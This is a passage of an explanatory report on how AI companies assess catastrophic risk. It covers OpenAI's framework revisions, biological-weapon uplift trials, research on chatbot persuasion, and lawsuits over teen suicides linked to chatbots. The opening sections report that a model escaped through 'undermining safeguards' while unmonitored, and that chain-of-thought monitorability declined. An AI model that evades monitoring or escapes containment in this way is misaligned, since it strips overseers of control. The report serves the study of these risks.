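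OpenAI also monitors what Astra does and the reasoning it writes out before acting, known as its chain of thought. Under the system announced in August, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI's report on the finished model describes a substantial decline in how well its chain of thought can be monitored, so one of the safeguards was becoming less reliable as the model became more dangerous.

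Precautions tied to measured capability can also be too weak if people underestimate the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### A framework under revision

Constantin describes OpenAI's August announcement as a decision to rewrite the framework. OpenAI used the milder word "evolve" and said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing rules. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but when it rated Astra Critical, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

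The 2023 draft made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for running the tests and maintaining the framework. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but the company says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because a company can keep a team's name while moving its staff and duties elsewhere. The Safety Advisory Group could still review models without the team, but it would depend on other staff for the evidence.

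OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, notes that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is organised by stage of a model's life. It covers containing models during research, monitoring them when staff use them, and preventing misuse and misaligned behaviour after release. The change of emphasis fits the Hugging Face break-in, which depended on "long-range autonomy" and "undermining safeguards", two abilities that the 2025 framework had left on its research list.

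## Tests of whether AI helps people make weapons of mass destruction

Nearly every list of severe AI risks includes CBRN weapons, and biological weapons usually come first, because a contagious disease can keep spreading after an attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, give COVID-19 as an example of the damage even a moderate pandemic can do. They also worry that individuals and small groups, not only governments, can use AI.

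Biological weapons also depend less than nuclear ones on materials that governments can control, and ordinary university laboratories have much of the equipment for growing microbes. Know-how is therefore a larger part of the difficulty, and chatbots supply it. Researchers disagree about how much easier this makes it to build a weapon.

### Dangerous capabilities

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities proposed testing AI models for extreme risks before a disaster occurs. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* asks developers to test for "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at hacking or manipulation, and to test separately whether a model is inclined to use those capabilities for harm.

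*Concrete Problems* dealt with systems that do something their designers did not intend. A chatbot that teaches a terrorist microbiology answers questions correctly, as its designers wanted, but it could help the terrorist make a weapon. A model can therefore count as dangerous before it has hurt anyone, and the skill that makes it dangerous may be the one that vaccine researchers value most.

As engineers use the terms, a dangerous capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk. A test that finds one doesn't measure how likely anyone is to exploit it. It also doesn't establish that the model makes a difference, since the same person might have managed with a textbook.

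### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with the other tools available. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet and the model or the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment tends to even out differences in talent and education, so a large gap between the groups is probably due to the model.

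Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed with the internet alone, and 15 of another 50 succeed with both the internet and the model. The model users succeed 1.5 times as often. But even if the model were useless, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in four. Researchers therefore report a range of plausible ratios along with the observed ratio, and the range is wide when the groups are small.

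As in OpenAI's automated tests, the people in these trials often use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous questions.

### The trials of 2024

In the RAND study by Mouton and colleagues, experts played malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use an AI model. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

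A few days later, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). For the study, it recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people at about student level, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

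The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and the students did not. The difference between 0.88 and 0.25 may be partly due to the students' model refusing to answer, so it's weak evidence that AI helps experts more than beginners.

The trial had only about 25 people in each of its four groups, so it could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. GPT-4 also could not browse the web during the trial. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither study was conclusive. RAND recruited only 15 groups, so one unusually able team could shift the result.

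OpenAI also noticed in the search records that participants had less trouble than it expected finding detailed information online, even about quite dangerous pathogens. That leaves less for a chatbot to add, but it also suggests that a lack of information isn't the only obstacle to making a biological weapon.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards if a model could give people with a basic technical background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below this threshold. In a later account, Anthropic wrote that it "could no longer confidently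 rule out" that its most advanced model gave such help.

This rule reverses the usual burden of proof. A regulator normally has to point to a danger before making a factory install a safety guard, but Anthropic had to add safeguards unless it could produce evidence of safety.

Part of the evidence was an uplift trial, described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Anthropic's Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute's comparison lists no such trial for six other AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, although OpenAI had run its own a year earlier.

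Anthropic's post on biological risk, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, reports that people using Claude 4 models scored much higher and that their plans had "substantially fewer critical failures". According to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, experts who probed the model saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but the new models also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

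The trial was small and its participants only produced a written plan, so it could not show whether anyone could carry the plan out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* asked whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision. Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 made attacks feasible, and a large improvement in a small trial is a fair reason for that doubt. The tests would not have supported the stronger claim that the model did make attacks feasible.

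Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes separate AI systems that the company added to check what users ask and what Claude answers, and to block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They are meant to stop an attacker from extracting long chains of instructions, not to hide every fact that already appears in textbooks. Anthropic also uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, since the model's files are so large that a thief would need time to copy them. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

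### On paper and at the bench

Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices with AI models from 2025, and their results differ sharply. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used written questions and computer work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used laboratory work. In both trials, the comparison group had the internet but no AI.

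| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks |
| Main result | AI users were 4.16 times as accurate | 5.2% of AI users finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of the others |
| Ratio of AI users to others, with 95% interval | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

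The laboratory tasks modelled the steps a scientist takes to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The interval in the table is wide enough to include both a three-quarters cut in success and more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it was likely to find "no significant difference" even if AI helped considerably.

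The AI group did better on partial measures of success. In growing cells, the task where most people succeeded, 68.8% of the AI group managed it, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3% did. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that combines all the tasks estimates that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It does suggest that the gain from AI is smaller in the lab than the fourfold gain on written tasks.

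Written tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. In a laboratory, the beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Some of the work is also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' trust in their models fell between the second week and the eighth.

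Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Their scores show how well specialists answer hard questions quickly, which is a poor guide to what they could do in a laboratory over several months. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Epoch AI also points out that AI systems now score close to the maximum on most public written tests, which makes it hard to tell a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

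### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Many people took the laboratory result as evidence that the need for hands-on skill stops amateurs from making weapons. To check, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, which designs many of the biology tests AI companies use, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing the physical work.

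The notebooks show that 29 people in the AI group used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If all 12 people who completed the task were among those 29, the success rate for the physical work was 41%. The original analysis suggests a rate of only 21%, because it counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials. Many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

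So some of the failures began with bad advice from the models, and better models could fix those. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% is an upper estimate, though, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Another 17 people had everything right on paper and still failed. Correct advice on replayed questions also doesn't show that a newer model would help a new group of beginners finish the work.

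### The newest system cards

AI companies publish most of their current evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards now use two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

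Anthropic repeated its written uplift trial with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it tested before the current series. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card, participants' scores averaged 0.27 in the control group and 0.68 with the strongest form of assistance. Plans that people made with the model still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier Claude model.

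In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had passed even the lower threshold, CB-1, and treated it as though it had. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts average 0.22. But biologists who worked with it on catastrophic scenarios gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. One of three chemists gave it a zero. Reviewers found that it made overconfident plans, guessed at quantities and rarely had new ideas. Users who knew the subject caught these errors more often than other users.

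Anthropic also doubts one of its automated tests, because a design can pass even if it would not work biologically. It plans to drop the test. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how much the CB-2 decision depends on exercises with human participants, which are slow to run and hard for outsiders to repeat.

By November the estimates had risen again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes graders who estimated that the work some teams did in 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not specified what score would have put it above. This is a serious gap, because without a limit set in advance, a company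 can describe each result as a modest increase on the last one.

OpenAI has begun to test what a model can do with less human involvement. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran part of a simulated laboratory using harmless organisms. If AI can direct automated equipment, a beginner's lack of practical laboratory skill will matter less. However, a simulation leaves out spills, contamination and broken machines, the kind of problems that written tests had missed.

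### Proof and precaution

Critics of warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons argue that the real obstacles are practical skill and materials, and that companies impose restrictions because of abilities they have not confirmed but cannot rule out. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

The argument from skill relies on "tacit knowledge", know-how that is hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic laboratory techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic skills.

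The laboratory trial's results offer some support to both sides. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, which was better than the researchers had expected. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and no need to hide their work. People may learn individual basic skills quickly but still struggle to combine them.

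The trial can't settle how much of an obstacle materials are, because the researchers supplied them. Anthropic argues in a post on biological risk that cheaper supplies and standard equipment are making materials less of an obstacle. If so, know-how matters more, which makes a chatbot that provides it more of a concern.

Defenders of precaution say that waiting for proof is unacceptable when the proof would be a pandemic. The engineers' arithmetic can support them. Suppose that attackers would cause a pandemic once in 10,000 years without AI, that it would kill ten million people, and that AI makes it 1.4 times as likely. AI then adds an average of 400 deaths a year. At the £1.65 million that HSE once used as the value of preventing a death, safeguards that removed the added risk would be worth £660 million a year. If attackers would cause such a pandemic only once in a million years, the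 figures fall to four deaths and £6.6 million a year. Both pandemic rates are invented, and an uplift trial can't supply a real one, because it measures how much a model helps people who try to cause a pandemic, not how many will try.

Precautions against misuse can also hinder legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the model's safeguards in August 2026 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too many legitimate ones. It kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology. Biomedical organisations can now apply for Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This lets researchers whom Anthropic approves work with fewer restrictions, but a student or an independent scientist may find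 it harder to qualify.

Evidence also comes from records of real use. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026). *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counts five cases. These cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon, since defensive research can look much the same. But the users were scientists, whereas the large trials had studied beginners. Experts are better at catching a model's mistakes, so results from beginners may understate how much AI helps experts.

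### Evidence that would settle more of it

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would do the most to resolve the dispute, but the new trial would have to be much larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 320 people per group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Hong and colleagues had less than a quarter as many per group. A longer trial would also help, because more people would finish and each group could be smaller.

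Such a trial should include a group with some scientific training and require participants to acquire their own materials, using harmless substitutes. If the groups with AI still did no better than those without it, the case for strict safeguards would be much weaker. If trained participants regularly completed the whole sequence with AI but not without it, that would refute the argument that people using AI would still lack the necessary practical skill.

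Before testing, companies could announce how much uplift would lead them to tighten their safeguards and how little would let them loosen them, so that either result would affect what they do. OpenAI wrote in January 2024 that nobody knew what size of effect would be meaningful. Mowshowitz was still asking Anthropic for a numerical threshold in November 2026.

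## Misinformation and mass persuasion

In February 2019, OpenAI held back a language model, GPT-2, because people might use it to mass-produce falsehoods. This was nearly five years before the company published its first trial on biological weapons. GPT-2 had learned from eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could write a coherent story for a page or more, but it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

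OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts and spam as possible misuses. Dario Amodei co-wrote it, although his earlier *Concrete Problems* had been about accidents. The announcement quotes OpenAI's charter, which had predicted that "safety and security concerns" would lead the company to publish less. OpenAI therefore treated machine-written falsehoods as a safety problem in 2019, serious enough to delay a release.

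### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI first released a version 8% the size of the full model, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. MIT Technology Review reported that researchers disagreed about whether this was a sensible precaution or a publicity stunt.

The delay gave outside partners time to run tests. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In November OpenAI reported credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes of the model, with 6.07 for the medium one, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was so small, the company felt more comfortable releasing the full model. But under OpenAI's later framework, which used a fixed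 baseline, the full rise of 0.84 points from the medium model to the largest would have counted.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2 model, but the company thought a usable filter would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 out of every million.

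OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse", only some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. That could mean the fear was exaggerated, that the delay worked, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The delay probably didn't prevent much misuse, since more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated the model.

### Persuasion on OpenAI's list and off it

OpenAI (2023) included persuasion as one of the four risks in the draft framework it published that December. Changing somebody's mind usually takes effort, such as a long conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI feared that a model could produce any content within its abilities almost for free.

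| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible effect |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person | Cheap help for scams, biased journalism and campaigns |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act against their own interest | A weapon for controlling whole countries |

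Researchers can compare a chatbot with an op-ed, but a trial comparing a chatbot with a "country-wide change agent" is hard to imagine. Nobody therefore knew how to test for the level at which the draft would have blocked a release.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category, saying that these risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not specify which of the five criteria they failed. It argued that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, its rules for model behavior, and investigations of misuse.

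Slow, diffuse harm most clearly fails the criterion that damage be immediate or impossible to remedy. If chatbots made people slightly more distrustful of elections every year, the damage would be gradual, and other people would have years to argue back. A misled electorate also doesn't fit OpenAI's measure of severity, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Propaganda can lead to mass killing, but only through the decisions of many people, so a model's test results can't closely track that harm.

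OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its research list, as it did with nuclear weapons. Persuasion appears there only as social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), which is mentioned under long-range autonomy. A leader who won power through manipulation could abolish the next election, which would be hard to remedy. The case for excluding persuasion entirely is therefore weaker than the case for not letting it block a release.

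*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports several objections to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI fakes, called it a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies dropping risks from consideration just as their systems approach them. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, argued that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous" to children and to people in authoritarian states, using "existentially" to cover much more than human extinction.

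An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision anonymously. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, which is less clearly defined than a weapons attack and hard to evaluate before release. But terms of service take effect only once a model is in use, and they bind OpenAI's customers rather than OpenAI, so they offer little protection if the company itself, or a government pressuring it, wants the chatbot to favour one side.

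In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding a capability level for harmful manipulation, which EU rules also treat as a risk category. The level concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The phrase "identified high stakes contexts" lets the company choose particular settings to test instead of trying to measure an effect on society as a whole.

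In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still described the level as "exploratory". It had published a study that randomly assigned people to a source without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model without that instruction, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, next to CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

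### What chatbots can do in an experiment

Much of the best evidence comes from the British AI Security Institute. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved their ratings almost 12 points further than those of a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

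Tailoring arguments to each voter, which people often worry AI will do, made them less than half a point more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added 1.6 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive. After the researchers trained a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, to pick its most persuasive replies, it was as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Controls at the largest companies would not stop somebody from doing the same.

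The methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. A chatbot could therefore swing opinion with carefully chosen true statements, which makes persuasion a separate problem from misinformation.

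Effects on candidate choice are smaller. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,306 Americans in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale, about four times the effect of an average political advertisement (Bailey and Torres, 2025). A shift of this size on the scale is not equivalent to 3.9% of the vote. About a third of the effect lasted a month (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

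In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the institute's researchers compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. They paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to prepare for issues the debaters had chosen. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

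These models have clearly passed the level on OpenAI's 2023 scale that compares them with a random person. It is unclear whether beating a debating champion makes a model a "country-wide change agent".

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

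How much a message changes people's opinions may not predict whether they act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause, so the AI was mostly mobilising supporters. A company that tests only for changes of opinion would miss this effect, although signing a petition is far less demanding than most political acts.

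### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All these experiments paid people to sit through an argument, but a chatbot can also insert claims into conversations about other subjects. An unplanned demonstration came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once. The greater fear is that a company could do this too subtly for users to notice.

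*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested that fear with a chatbot built for the study, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group had an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third did too, but at the end each member had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

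The open argument moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's views typically vary). Eight weeks of stealth moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that the open argument would shift a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, and stealth would shift it by one point.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never saw it mentioned. A passing mention is also much weaker than a sustained argument, and the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068. The stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

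An open argument can also be less persuasive when people suspect its source is biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. This reduced ChatGPT's effect on their economic misconceptions by 28%, though most of the effect remained.

The stealth experiment made persuasion easier than normal in some ways, since participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and few Americans have firm views on basic income. It also made persuasion harder, because the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. A determined company could probably exceed 0.034, but it would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make it easier to catch.

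### Elections and influence operations

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected many convincing fakes. That January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI-generated copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary, but the result doesn't show how many people stayed home because of the call.

After the elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI that the magazine *Wired* had collected from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Both findings are evidence against the idea that fakes overwhelmed voters, but they are counts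 of content and don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind. Fact-checkers also can't rate what they don't see, such as private messages and conversations with chatbots.

Influence operations, in which a government or a hired firm hides behind false identities, have adopted AI. In May 2024 OpenAI described five that had used its models, with links to Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None scored above two on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. But these were the ones OpenAI caught, and a more skilful operation might have been harder to find.

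Morgan Wack and colleagues later studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had started using a language model in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This is close to what OpenAI had feared in 2019, that language models would make propaganda cheaper to produce, but it does not show that the site changed opinion in any country.

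The evidence from 2024 is mostly about posts, pictures and recordings. Hackenburg and colleagues write that by 2026 campaigns and covert operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, the more persuasive format in the experiments. Voters seldom started such conversations themselves. Velez and colleagues report from Anthropic's figures that in one week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterms, about 0.5% of American conversations with the company's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation.

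### Adding up small effects

None of this rules out an effect large enough to decide an election, because an effect that size can be too small for even a well-run experiment to detect. Suppose 20 million voters use a chatbot that quietly favours one side, and it shifts their votes by one percentage point, the stealth experiment's estimate. That is 200,000 votes, more than the margin in many national elections. But the experiment's plausible values ranged from a 1.6-point shift away from the favoured side to a 3.7-point shift towards it, so the true effect could also be zero. A trial of the same design would need about 37,000 people to detect a one-point shift reliably, and only 2,566 completed this one.

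The engineers' matrix helps somewhat here, because it gives weight to frequent harms even when each one is negligible. But it treats them as separate injuries, like the bruised fingers in the warehouse. Votes combine into a single result, so small shifts can produce one large and lasting change. Changing someone's mind is also not an injury in itself. Other researchers have used the same kind of conversation to talk people out of conspiracy theories, so the harm depends on who is steering the chatbot and towards what.

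OpenAI's threshold works best for a capability that leads to a recognisable disaster, which the company can try to prevent by holding back a model. With persuasion, there may be no single model whose release makes the difference, because the effect depends on how many people use the chatbot, how often politics comes up and what instructions the company gives it, which can change long after the model is tested. Velez and colleagues therefore suggest that outsiders regularly send chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. Such audits could catch a change like the one in their experiment before its effect on opinion was large enough to measure.

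## Chatbots and psychological harm

Persuasion worries people mostly because slight effects can add up across millions of voters. The deaths of two teenagers drew attention back to severe harm to individuals. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a deep relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

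OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in the same month that Adam Raine died by suicide. A single suicide falls far below the framework's threshold for severe harm. The engineering tradition had also treated psychological harm as peripheral. Much of the pressure to treat it as a safety problem came from families who sued, and later from state governments.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

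Character.AI's chatbots play celebrities, fictional characters or characters that users invent, and their replies often describe gestures and facial expressions. Two former Google researchers launched the company in 2021, and investors soon valued it at $1 billion.

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. KEYT reports that she alleged the company lacked safeguards to stop her son from developing an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, which led him to withdraw from his family. She also alleged that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents, he was messaging the chatbot in the moments before he died.

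These two allegations need different evidence. To prove the first, Garcia would have to show that the chatbot made her son's condition worse. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health, which makes the chatbot's effect harder to separate from other causes. The second could hold even if his distress had nothing to do with the chatbot, just as a factory can be at fault for a missing guard on a machine regardless of why a worker stumbled into it.

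Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. The judge rejected that defence and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling allowed Garcia to argue that a chatbot can be a defective product.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the argument. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. In late February the settlement was still pending and lawyers were arguing over fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Character.AI agreed to settle five cases in all. The settlements leave open whether a chatbot company is legally responsible for a user's suicide, and Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved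 Chatbot Issues*, expects litigation to continue for a long time.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health services, and in October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million and gives the cost of development as the main cause. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story, adds that the company was competing with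 much larger ones. The legal claims probably added to the problems of an already weak business.

A little-known company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

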